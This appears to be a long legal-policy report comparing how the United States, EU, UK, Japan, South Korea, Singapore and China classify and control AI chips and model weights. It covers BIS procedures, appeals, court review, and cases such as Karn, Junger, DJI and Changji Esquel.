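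For a quick answer, an exporter can call or email BIS's exporter services office, which answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal year 2025. These answers have limited legal value, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 748.1 General provisions* (2024) BIS gives formal classifications, opinions and licensing decisions only through its application procedures.

IAPS thinks AI could shorten the queue. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a few sample items and access to the regulations. The model identified an Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerator board from a picture alone, and it combined the control list with definitions elsewhere in the EAR. But it sometimes relied on hints, such as numbers in a description that matched the thresholds of one entry. Real applications contain a lot of irrelevant material, so IAPS wants BIS to run a pilot with realistic documents. It also argues that checking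 a classification takes a person as long as making one, so the model saves no work unless it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. In the accelerator's case, a model could do the arithmetic instantly, but somebody at BIS would still have to decide what "logic die" means.

### Advisory opinions

A classification concerns only the product. If the start-up wants to know whether a particular sale needs a licence, it can ask BIS for an advisory opinion by letter, by email or through BIS's website. BIS is supposed to answer within 30 days. The request must include everything the company knows about the parties and the end use, along with the model number, the ECCN if known and the technical documents.

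Suppose the chip is in 3A090.b and a data centre in Frankfurt wants 6,000 of them to rent to two unrelated Chinese companies, 3,000 each. The tenants exceed the threshold of the November data-centre control only if they are counted together. The start-up could use a request for an advisory opinion, but not a classification request, to ask BIS whether to count them that way.

BIS will also advise whether it is likely to grant a licence, but its answer doesn't oblige it to issue one. One reason is that other departments also review applications, and a favourable opinion from BIS can't bind departments that haven't yet seen the application. In fiscal year 2023, an interagency committee considered 614 cases on which the reviewing departments disagreed.

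Policy may also change between the opinion and the application, as it did in January 2026 for H200 sales to China and in November for rented computing power.

### Does the item belong to BIS at all?

An ECCN applies only if the product does not fall under another agency. Weapons and other defence articles are on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The EAR do not apply to items on that list, so they have no ECCN. BIS has no authority to decide which of the two systems covers an item, so when it puts a chip in 3A991.p, it means only that this is the right entry if the chip is subject to the EAR.

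The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended its regulations, apparently because exporters had misunderstood the scope of its classifications and advisory opinions. *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) announced that BIS would print a reminder on every classification. Exporters may not cite a classification as proof that an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), or an advisory opinion as proof that no other agency controls the item.

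Suppose the start-up adapts its accelerator for a missile's guidance computer and sends BIS only the datasheet. BIS may well assign the same ECCN as before. The State Department could still find that the adapted chip is a defence article, and the BIS ruling would not protect the start-up from a charge of exporting it without a State Department licence.

One passage in the EAR appears to contradict this. Under § 750.2, which also sets the 14-day limit, BIS informs the applicant of the proper classification, "e.g., whether or not the item is subject to" the EAR. BIS last amended that section in 2007, and the explicit disclaimers date from 2010. The disclaimers are also more specific and appear on the rulings themselves, so an exporter would be unwise to rely on the older phrase.

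An exporter with real doubts about which department has jurisdiction over its product asks the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination. Under *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the company files an electronic form and doesn't have to register as an arms exporter first. State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the product's form, fit, function and performance, as well as the history of its design, development and use. An accelerator that originated in a defence research contract might therefore need this procedure even if a civilian chip with the same specifications would not.

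State can also control an item that isn't described elsewhere on the Munitions List if the item gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. In that case, State considers the controls other countries impose, including those agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The company should get a preliminary response within 10 working days. If it has no final answer after 45 days, it can ask State to speed up the case. It can also appeal within the department. A company can use the same procedure to seek the removal of an item already on the Munitions List, but under the eCFR's *§ 120.4 Commodity jurisdiction*, State must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing it.

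The State Department makes the final decision on which system applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only makes recommendations, and it made 191 in fiscal year 2023. The BIS page *Commodity Jurisdiction* says that the determination only identifies the proper licensing authority and doesn't approve an export. If State decides that the accelerator is not a defence article, the start-up still has to find its ECCN.

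### Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

Other governments divide these questions differently, and some give exporters a firmer answer than BIS does.

| Country and authority | What an exporter can get | Time limit | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) | An opinion on whether an item is listed, or a decision that a planned export needs no licence | No fixed limit | The opinion is evidence for customs; the decision is binding for the export it describes |
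| United Kingdom: Export Control Joint Unit | Advice on whether an item is listed | No statutory limit | The exporter remains responsible; the advice doesn't bind a court |
| Japan: Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | Guidance on how to read the rules, but ordinarily no official classification | None | The exporter's own classification is what customs examines |
| South Korea: trade ministry, through its agency KOSTI | An official determination of whether an item is listed | 15 days | Valid for two years |

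Germany's opinion on listing, the *Auskunft zur Güterliste*, resembles an American classification. BAFA's engineers compare the product with the EU and German lists and don't consider who will receive it, so an end-use control may still require a licence. The *Nullbescheid*, a decision that no licence is needed, has no close American equivalent. BAFA issues it after examining one planned export, including the recipient and the end use, and it covers only the transaction the company described. It is an administrative act, which binds BAFA unless formally withdrawn, and customs must respect it too. A company that expects to need a licence can also ask BAFA whether it would grant one before signing a contract.

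Germany sets no fixed time limit, but under its general law on administrative courts, an exporter who has applied for a formal decision can usually sue if the authority fails, without good reason, to decide within three months.

British advice works more like an informal American opinion. The Export Control Joint Unit compares the item with the British lists, but the exporter still has to check the end-use controls. HM Revenue and Customs enforces the law at the border, and a court may read the list differently from the officials. Written advice would still help an exporter in a criminal case, because the most serious offence requires an intention to evade the control, which is hard to prove against someone who followed official advice.

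Japan relies most heavily on the exporter. A company prepares a written classification (*gaihi hantei*) or obtains one from the manufacturer, and customs officers may ask to see it. Companies that export regularly must appoint someone responsible for classification. METI answers questions about what the rules mean, and the industry body CISTEC helps with difficult products for a fee, but CISTEC's view has no official force. A Japanese trading company with the Californian accelerator would probably ask the start-up for a certificate. If the start-up had counted the second die wrongly, the Japanese exporter would still be responsible for the classification.

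South Korea lets exporters classify products themselves or request an official determination online under its Foreign Trade Act. Unlike an American classification, the Korean determination expires, so a company that sells the same chip for three years has to apply again even if the chip has not changed. It has to check the classification sooner if the government amends the list.

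## Who can overturn a classification or a control?

An American exporter who disagrees with a BIS ruling can appeal to the head of BIS, whose decision is final. Challenging that decision in court is hard, because Congress has exempted export controls from the law people normally use to sue federal agencies. Judges still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but exporters seldom win them. In Germany, a court can decide for itself whether a chip matches a list entry.

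### Appeals under section 756.2

Suppose BIS decides that the Californian start-up's accelerator belongs in 3A090.b, because only the larger of its two dies counts towards the area. The start-up can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* allows an appeal by any person "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of the agency, so a customer who loses a delivery might qualify too.

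The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the ruling. It must explain in writing how the ruling harms the start-up and why BIS should change it. The start-up can ask for an informal hearing when it files, but the Under Secretary may refuse. At a hearing, the start-up presents its case orally from documents already in the file, and courtroom rules of evidence don't apply.

The Under Secretary can delegate the decision to another BIS official. Whoever decides may consider any information and consult anyone, and the start-up has no express right to see all of that material. The decision must be in writing and give reasons, but the only deadline is "a reasonable time". Until then, the start-up must treat its chip as a 3A090.b item unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

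Section 756.2 excludes several kinds of decision:

- issuing, amending or revoking a regulation, though anyone may ask BIS to change one at any time
- civil penalties and most orders that bar a company from exporting, which have their own procedure
- refusals to remove or change an entry on the Entity List or on two similar lists, of military end users and of parties BIS could not verify
- decisions on whether one particular licence exception covers certain military equipment

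Under the first exclusion, the start-up can argue that its second die is a "logic die", but not that 3.2 is a foolish threshold for performance density. Philip Karn, an American engineer, ran into this limit in 1997, after he asked for a classification of a diskette containing the source code of encryption programs. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, put eleven of the programs in ECCN 5D002 and three in EAR99, and classified the whole diskette as 5D002.

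Karn accepted that the programs matched the entry, but argued that the controls were unconstitutional, that the same code could be exported freely in a printed book, and that foreigners could get such software anyway. In the Department of Commerce's *Appeal of Commodity Classification G007075* (1997), Under Secretary William Reinsch replied that this was a request to reconsider the regulations. He still answered the arguments and upheld the classification. He wrote that code on a diskette can run almost at once, whereas someone must first scan or type in a printed listing and correct the errors. He could not consider foreign availability, because the President had ordered the department to disregard it for these products.

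An appeal is more promising for the start-up, which disputes only how BIS applied the entry to its chip. But a company still waiting for a ruling probably can't appeal under section 756.2, because BIS has not yet taken an action to appeal.

### Appealing an is-informed letter

The rules do not exclude is-informed letters from appeal, so a company can apparently appeal one. Nvidia, for example, could have asked the Under Secretary to reconsider the H20 letter of April 2025. But it would have had to dispute a judgment about Chinese supercomputers that the agency's leaders had presumably already approved, and without a stay it could not have shipped H20s to China while it waited.

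It is unclear whether Anthropic could have appealed under section 756.2 in June 2026. The section covers actions "taken by BIS", but Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter imposing the controls himself, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the section did apply, Kessler, as head of BIS, would have had to overrule his own superior to grant an appeal. The 45 days to appeal would have run until 27 July. Anthropic negotiated instead, and Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June.

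An appeal against such a letter can also become moot if BIS puts the same requirement into a regulation, because the exporter can then only ask the agency to amend the regulation. Just Security points out that these letters often come before broader public restrictions.

### When departments disagree over a licence

BIS reviews licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, the dispute goes first to the Operating Committee, whose chair comes from the Commerce Department and makes the decision. A department that objects has five days to take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote. From there it can go to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the President. The departments are supposed to resolve an application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days.

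Only a department can escalate a case. The exporter has no seat on the committees and may never learn which department objected. If all four departments want to refuse, none of them will escalate the case, however weak their reasons. Escalation can also hurt an exporter. If the chair decides to approve the start-up's sale of 6,000 accelerators to Frankfurt, the Defense Department can escalate the case and get the approval reversed.

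The exporter can object before and after this process. Before refusing a licence, BIS normally tells the applicant that it intends to do so and allows 20 days for a reply. After a formal refusal, the applicant can appeal under section 756.2.

### What the courts will not review

People who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It requires agencies to consult the public on most new rules, and it lets a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary, unlawful or without adequate evidence. Section 4821 of title 50, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts Commerce's functions under the Export Control Reform Act from these provisions, with exceptions for penalty proceedings.

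The Defense Department lists "Chinese military companies" under a different statute with no such exemption, so the Chinese drone maker DJI could use the APA to challenge its listing. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected three of DJI's four arguments and gave the Pentagon's inferences considerable latitude. But the Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The court held that the unclassified record did not support that finding and sent the case back. A company on the BIS Entity List can't get a court to check the evidence in this way.

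A company can still bring an "ultra vires" claim, which argues that the agency acted beyond its powers. The D.C. Circuit (2022) set out three conditions for such a claim in a case that FedEx brought against the Commerce Department. Congress must not have ruled out all judicial review, the company must have no other route to a court, and the agency must have plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, rather than made an ordinary mistake of law or fact.

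FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges over 53 shipments to restricted recipients. It argued that BIS could not hold a carrier liable for aiding a violation it didn't know about. FedEx lost because the statute mentions wilfulness for criminal penalties but not for civil ones. The company also asked for a test that would be easier for it to meet, arguing that Congress had withdrawn only APA review, not all review. The court refused because that test would have restored much of the review Congress had withdrawn.

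Eleven days later the same court applied the test to the Entity List. BIS had listed Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, over forced labour. The company denied the accusation and argued that the statute allows listings for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit cited a clause that lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, unless the law prohibits it. The court found no clear prohibition and refused to examine whether BIS had enough facts to support the listing. It upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction, which was not a final judgment on the listing. In March 2023 BIS amended its regulations to state expressly that human rights abuses can be grounds for listing.

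The test has not become easier to meet since. In *NRC v. Texas*, a 2025 case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court kept ultra vires review very narrow and repeated an older comparison with a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Ordinary review has meanwhile become stricter, because in 2024 the Court told judges in APA cases to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Exporters don't benefit from that change, so they are now at a greater disadvantage to other companies when they challenge an agency.

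These rulings weaken arguments against BIS's recent AI controls. Critics of the data-centre rule stress that Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Changji Esquel made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the court answered that a new law may simply settle a dispute and that an unenacted bill prohibits nothing. The clause on "any other action" would also help BIS.

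The objection that Anthropic's letter was too broad rests on section 744.22(b), a regulation that covers only "specific" exports, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that violating a regulation can ever be ultra vires. The objection that answering a query isn't an export is stronger, because the statute itself defines "export", but a judge would have to find Commerce's reading patently wrong. If section 4817 requires an interagency process before interim controls, skipping that process might be the strongest ground, although Commerce could rely on its other legal basis. No court tested these objections, because Legion dropped its suit.

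The start-up's argument about the second die would be least likely to succeed, because it concerns how BIS applied an entry to one product, and ultra vires review does not cover that.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Exporters can still bring constitutional claims despite the bar on ordinary judicial review, and encryption exporters relied on such claims in the 1990s. At first the State Department controlled encryption as a munition. In 1994 it told Karn that he could export the book *Applied Cryptography* but not a diskette containing the source code printed in the book. He sued after two internal appeals failed.

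In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing the classification of Karn's code. Karn had argued that Congress protected only the wording of the Munitions List, not the decision that a given product matches it. Richey thought this would let every disappointed exporter go to court. He noted that another court had refused to review whether certain laser mirrors fell under the Commerce list, even with an exporter's criminal conviction at stake. He considered Karn's free-speech claim but rejected it because the government was regulating the code regardless of any ideas it expressed.

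The President moved export control of most encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, while Karn's appeal of Richey's ruling was pending. The appeals court then sent the case back without reversing Richey, so that the lower court could reconsider the APA claim. In a brief to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government acknowledged that no statute barred that claim any longer. The old export statute had lapsed, and the emergency powers that kept the regulations in force contained no similar bar. Karn's case ended without a ruling in his favour after the government relaxed its encryption controls in January 2000. Congress restored the bar on such claims in 2018.

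Daniel Bernstein did better for a time. As a graduate student in California he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, which the State Department classified as a defence article. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before publishing). She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce rules in 1997. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one in May 1999. That September the court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The new encryption rules came out before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

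Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Commerce told him he could export a printed book chapter containing code but needed a licence for most of the programs in electronic form. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code mainly performs functions rather than expressing ideas. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left the controls in place and sent the case back for the judge to consider the new rules.

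The Sixth Circuit's ruling is the only appeals-court decision for the programmers that still stands, and it lets the government regulate code if its security reasons are good enough. It is unclear how much the ruling helps AI developers. People can read and discuss source code, but a model can have a trillion weights that nobody reads, so a court might treat weights more like a machine. A developer that BIS barred from publishing its weights and the accompanying research would have a stronger free-speech claim than one that only sells access, while chipmakers can hardly use these cases at all.

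### Courts in Germany, the United Kingdom and China

| Country | Who reviews the decision | What they examine | Secret evidence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Under Secretary; courts only for constitutional and ultra vires claims | In court, the Constitution and clear statutory limits | BIS may show it to the judge without the exporter | An order against the unlawful action |
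| Germany | BAFA, then the administrative courts | The law and the facts, with more deference on foreign policy | The court can't base its judgment on files the exporter may not see | Cancellation, or an order to grant the licence or decide again |
| United Kingdom | Another official for licence refusals, then the High Court | Legality, rationality and fairness | Closed hearings, with a security-cleared advocate for the excluded party | Usually cancellation and a new decision |
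| China | The Ministry of Commerce, for dual-use licence refusals | Legality and appropriateness | The applicant can't see state secrets in the file | The ministry can change its decision; no further appeal |

A German exporter with the accelerator would do best to apply for a *Nullbescheid*, the binding decision that an export needs no licence. If BAFA refused, the company would have a month to object and could then sue. German judges treat the meaning of a list entry as a question of law. They could appoint an expert to explain what the second die does and then decide whether it counts. If the EU list itself was unclear, they could ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation would bind national courts throughout the EU. The main drawback is that a lawsuit can easily outlast the chip's commercial life.

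British judges concentrate on how the government reached its decision. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, challenged licences for arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and the High Court ruled against it in 2017 after hearing part of the evidence in closed session. Two years later the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted irrationally because they had not tried to assess whether earlier Saudi air strikes broke humanitarian law. The government had to decide again, and in 2020 it made that assessment and resumed licensing.

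China's Export Control Law of 2020 is the most restrictive of the four on licence refusals. A company can ask for administrative reconsideration, but the result is final. For a chip or another dual-use item, the Ministry of Commerce reviews its own refusal. A Chinese exporter is therefore in much the same position as an American exporter who disputes the facts, although the American can also attempt a constitutional or ultra vires claim.

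### The arguments for deference and for independent review

Courts have the strongest reason to defer when a decision depends on a prediction. Predicting whether H20s will end up in a military supercomputer requires intelligence reports and guesses about Chinese procurement, and judges have no particular skill at assessing either. Cremean attributes the courts' restraint partly to the expert analysis such decisions need. Delaying a control can also do lasting harm, because if a court wrongly suspends it for a month, no later judgment can bring back the chips exported in that time.

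This doesn't justify a bar on all ordinary review, because judges can defer without one. In DJI's case, the court gave the Pentagon's inferences "substantial deference" and still found the gap in its evidence. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, concluded in 1991 that the APA exemption for export controls was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it. The National Academies argued in a study that year that more review would not endanger security as long as courts avoided political questions. Congress still wrote the exemption into the 2018 statute.

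Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows that court review can uncover improper motives, but also that its outcome is hard to predict. In August 2026 a federal judge in California permanently blocked the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. She found that the stated security reasons didn't match the administrative record and concluded that officials were punishing a critic, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In September a divided panel in Washington ruled the other way in a related case, holding that the Pentagon had been justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case concerned export controls. If Commerce had used an is-informed letter for the same purpose, the company could still have alleged retaliation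 for its speech, but it could not have challenged the letter simply because the evidence was poor.

Richey's concern that review would bring too many lawsuits has some merit, because BIS handles so many classification requests. But most exporters accept their rulings, and few would pay for a lawsuit over a product they could redesign or license. The slowness of litigation is a more serious problem for supporters of review. DJI sued in October 2024 and won its partial victory in August 2026, two months after the Pentagon published a new list with new reasons.

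The case for an independent decision is strongest when the dispute is only about classification. A judge with a technical expert could decide whether a die that only moves data is a "logic die" without seeing intelligence or second-guessing foreign policy. If the government disliked the answer, BIS could rewrite the entry for future exports. Yet American law protects a BIS classification from ordinary court review as fully as it protects a judgment about Chinese military plans.

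## Where do national regimes differ on the same chip or model?

Under the European Union's 2025 entry for AI chips, a German court wouldn't have to decide whether the Californian accelerator's second die is a "logic die", because the entry has no test for performance density and the area of the silicon is therefore irrelevant. The entry's threshold is a TPP of 6,000, and the accelerator has 2,320. BIS might correctly put the chip in 3A090.b while German officials correctly find that it doesn't match the European entry.

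Governments agree most about the strongest chips. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all include servers with Nvidia H200 chips on their export control lists. They differ over weaker chips, customers and rented computing power. None of the three lists has an entry for model weights.

### The deadlock in Wassenaar

The European entry did not come from an agreed Wassenaar list. Russia has used its veto there since 2022 to block new controls, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Members still agreed on some changes in 2024, but could not agree on quantum computers, advanced chips or much of the equipment for making them.

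Some governments therefore acted alone. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the UK, and notes the risk of a patchwork of national controls. Others matched their entries informally. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on quantum computers and some chip technology. It called them consistent with those of several partners and committed to seeking to have them added to the multilateral list. The classification codes still differ, with quantum computers under 4A906 in the United States and 4A506 in the EU.

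To get around the veto, the EU used its dual-use regulation, which lets the Commission update the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments", as members of the Arrangement, to control additional items. The European Commission (2025) interpreted its powers as covering commitments that were not yet on the Arrangement's own list. The new entries are numbered in the 500s, which distinguishes them from entries adopted through the regimes.

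WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes this as sidestepping Moscow's veto. A chipmaker might object that states can't have accepted a commitment as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement if the Arrangement never adopted it. The Commission can reasonably answer that the regulation refers to what member states have accepted, not to what Wassenaar has published. The alternative was also worse for exporters, since each member state could have written its own entry.

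The procedure was slow by American standards. The Commission adopted the list on 8 September 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains. The list took effect on 15 November, almost six months after the member states made their commitments.

### Which AI chips do the new entries cover?

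The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) covers integrated circuits with a TPP of 6,000 or more in entry 3A501.a.16, and computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them in entry 4A507. It uses the American formula for TPP and, like the American rule, counts only dense operations. An H200 is well over the threshold.

Several chips have a TPP above the American threshold of 4,800 but below the European one. They include two Nvidia data-centre chips, the A100 at 4,992 and the L40S at about 5,860, both of which are in 3A090.a in the United States. Small, dense chips can also be on the American list alone, because the EU has no equivalent of the American rules on performance density.

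A worked example in the European text contains a mistake. It says a chip would reach 6,000 at 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first figure is correct, since 750 × 8 = 6,000, but 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the American threshold. The drafters apparently adapted the American note and changed only one of its two figures. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has the same mistake.

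The A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, falls below the threshold under the formula but above it under the example. The formula should prevail, because the entry sets the limit at 6,000 and the example only illustrates it. A cautious exporter would still ask for an official opinion.

The EU replaced the whole list on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) notes that the update expanded 3A501's coverage of integrated circuits, so exporters can't assume that the 2025 wording still applies. Member states may also add their own items. Finland's national list covers graphics processors and TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

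The UK listed advanced chips before the EU did, in a national entry, PL9013, that covered exports and electronic transfers to any destination. In December 2025 the government moved them to 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 to match the EU. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) gives Northern Ireland as one reason, because the EU list applies there directly. Controls in Northern Ireland and Great Britain can still differ temporarily. In 2025 the new EU list took effect in Northern Ireland on 15 November, a month before the British version did in Great Britain.

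Japan also extended its list outside Wassenaar. It added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, quantum computers in September 2024, and advanced chips in an update that took effect in May 2025.

Singapore has no TPP entry because it based its current list on the EU's 2024 list. If it copies a later EU list, it will adopt a TPP threshold for chips unless it leaves out the 500 series. Adopting the threshold would mean enforcing a control much like the American ones that its trade ministry has called unilateral.

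### Why the older measure ranks chips differently

Singapore's list does contain Wassenaar's older entry for powerful computers, 4A003.b, which uses a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP), expressed in weighted teraflops (WT). Wassenaar's members agreed on APP in December 2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The American threshold was 0.75 WT in 2006. Members have raised the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster, and it is now 70 WT.

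APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientists need that precision to simulate weather, aircraft or nuclear explosions, where small rounding errors build up. To calculate a computer's APP, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit speed, in trillions of operations a second, by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for "vector processors", which have long registers for working on many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others.

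AI models rarely need 64-bit numbers, and most of their calculations use 16, 8 or 4 bits. Space on a chip is limited, so designers can make a better AI chip by giving up 64-bit circuits. Nvidia has done this in its recent products. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and the 0.3 weight, since graphics processors probably don't meet the definition of a vector processor.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | 64-bit speed of eight chips (trillion operations per second) | APP of an eight-chip server |
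|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 536 | 161 WT |
| B200 | 36,000 | 296 | 89 WT |
| B300 | 54,000 | 10 | 3 WT |

Ranking the servers by APP reverses their ranking by TPP. An H200 server is well above the APP limit of 70, while a B300 server, with more than three times the TPP, is far below it. The higher weight would triple every APP figure, but the B300 server's would still be only 9.

Even the H200 result depends on whether the server's eight chips share memory, because exporters may add processors together only if they do. Sharing memory means that any processor can reach any part of the system's memory through hardware alone. Nvidia's connections let its chips read each other's memory directly, so the eight chips probably count together. If they didn't, the server would have the APP of a single H200, about 20, and would not match 4A003.b.

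Singapore therefore probably requires a permit for a server of H200s but may not for a server of much better AI chips. Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department lists the same 70 WT limit, so the same can happen there. The EU has kept the APP entry alongside the new one, 4A507, so an H200 server probably matches both entries, while a B300 server probably matches only 4A507.

### Four cases under six systems

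Each row of the table assumes that the exporter is in the place listed and that only that place's law applies. In practice, American law also covers H200s in Germany or Singapore. The table leaves out entries for encryption, which can cover a server separately.

| Exporter's location | Server with eight H200s | Closed weights sent abroad | Openly published weights | API access by a foreign user |
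|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Listed; the need for a licence depends on destination, owner and use | No entry for weights; embargoes and end-use controls apply | Outside the controls once published; unclear whether BIS could stop publication | No general requirement; unclear whether a letter can lawfully impose one |
| EU | Listed; authorisation needed outside the EU | No entry for weights; end-use controls may apply | Not listed; the status of the first upload is unclear | Generally no licence; sanctions ban AI services for some Russian customers |
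| United Kingdom | Listed; licence needed, possibly an open one | As in the EU | As in the EU | Generally no licence; sanctions may apply |
| Japan | Probably listed | Apparently no entry for weights; end-use controls may apply | Exempt, including the act of publishing | Probably no permit; unclear if the model itself were listed |
| Singapore | Probably listed because of its APP | Apparently no entry for weights; the catch-all may apply | Probably not listed | Probably no permit |
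| China | Probably controlled as a high-performance computer | Unclear; some AI technology needs a licence | Developers publish regularly; the legal limit is unclear | No known general requirement |

Malaysia takes a different approach from Singapore. It requires a permit for exports of American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

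### Closed weights without a list entry

Since the United States removed 4E091, neither a developer in San Francisco nor one in Paris will find model weights on the control list, so both have to check whether their model falls under an entry for something else.

The EU and the UK control technology that is "required" for a listed item. The British list defines "required" narrowly, as the part of the technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. A general model that helps an engineer design a chip hardly fits this definition, because it has many other uses. The argument for control would be stronger for a model trained only on one company's designs for a listed chip, because its weights might contain the controlled technology in another form.

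Cyber abilities are more likely to cause a problem. Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. Anthropic developed Mythos 5 for general use, so the entry probably wouldn't have covered it in Europe, regardless of its abilities. A company that trained a copy specifically to write and deliver exploits would have a weaker case that the entry doesn't apply. It could still argue that weights aren't software, because the British list defines software as one or more programmes and weights contain no instructions. The complete system, including the code that runs the model, would be easier to classify.

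If the weights match no control-list entry, end-use controls still apply, and they differ even within the EU. Throughout the EU, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may be for certain weapons or for military use in an embargoed country. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. Member states may also require authorisation when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. By May 2026, 15 had done so and Belgium had done so in part, according to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands were among the 11 that had not.

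Suppose a developer suspects that a customer in an embargoed country will put its model into military drones. In Sweden, that suspicion alone means the developer needs authorisation to send the weights. In France, it needs authorisation only if it knows about the military use or the authorities intervene. In Belgium, suspicion is enough for exporters in Flanders and Wallonia, but not in Brussels.

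### Published weights and the public domain

Wassenaar's lists exclude technology and software "in the public domain", and the EU and the UK have copied the exclusion. It covers anything made available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction. Because the exclusion applies to both technology and software, nobody has to decide whether model weights are one or the other to apply it.

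Weights that anyone can download and pass on under a permissive licence clearly qualify. Some "open" models are harder cases because the developer restricts dissemination by contract, for example by letting only approved people download the weights or by forbidding them to share copies with certain companies. A restriction on use, such as a ban on building weapons, doesn't stop people from passing on the weights. The lists don't address such licences.

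The exclusion also leaves a gap at the moment of publication, because it refers to material already made available, and a developer uploading new weights has not yet done that. The gap would matter only if the EU added weights to its control list. A Dutch court faced a similar question in 2013, when it held that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence to send a paper on bird flu to an American journal, even though the purpose was to publish it. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling the issue. Japan's exemption avoids the problem by expressly covering technology provided in order to make it public.

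The American exclusion is broader because it also exempts published material from end-use controls. The Wassenaar wording only removes an item from the control list, and European end-use controls cover unlisted items. A European authority could therefore try to stop a developer from sending published weights to a weapons laboratory, though this would achieve little because the laboratory could download them.

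A control on closed weights alone leaves out models that can sometimes break into a poorly defended network without human help. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with publication of its full weights scheduled for later that month. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports tests by British and American government institutes on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, it never ran code of its choice, which the best closed models did about 20 times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same results from them.

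### API access and rented chips

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) treats sending software or technology electronically outside the Union as an export, as well as making it available in electronic form to people there. Answering a query from Brazil doesn't appear to export the model, because the weights stay in Frankfurt. European law has no general counterpart to the American deemed export, so a Brazilian engineer employed in Frankfurt can normally work with controlled technology without an export licence.

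Japanese law is less clear. The trade ministry interprets "providing" technology as making it available for others to use. A customer who uses a program over a network might fit that description even without receiving a copy. For now this probably doesn't matter for AI models, because a permit is needed only if the program itself is controlled.

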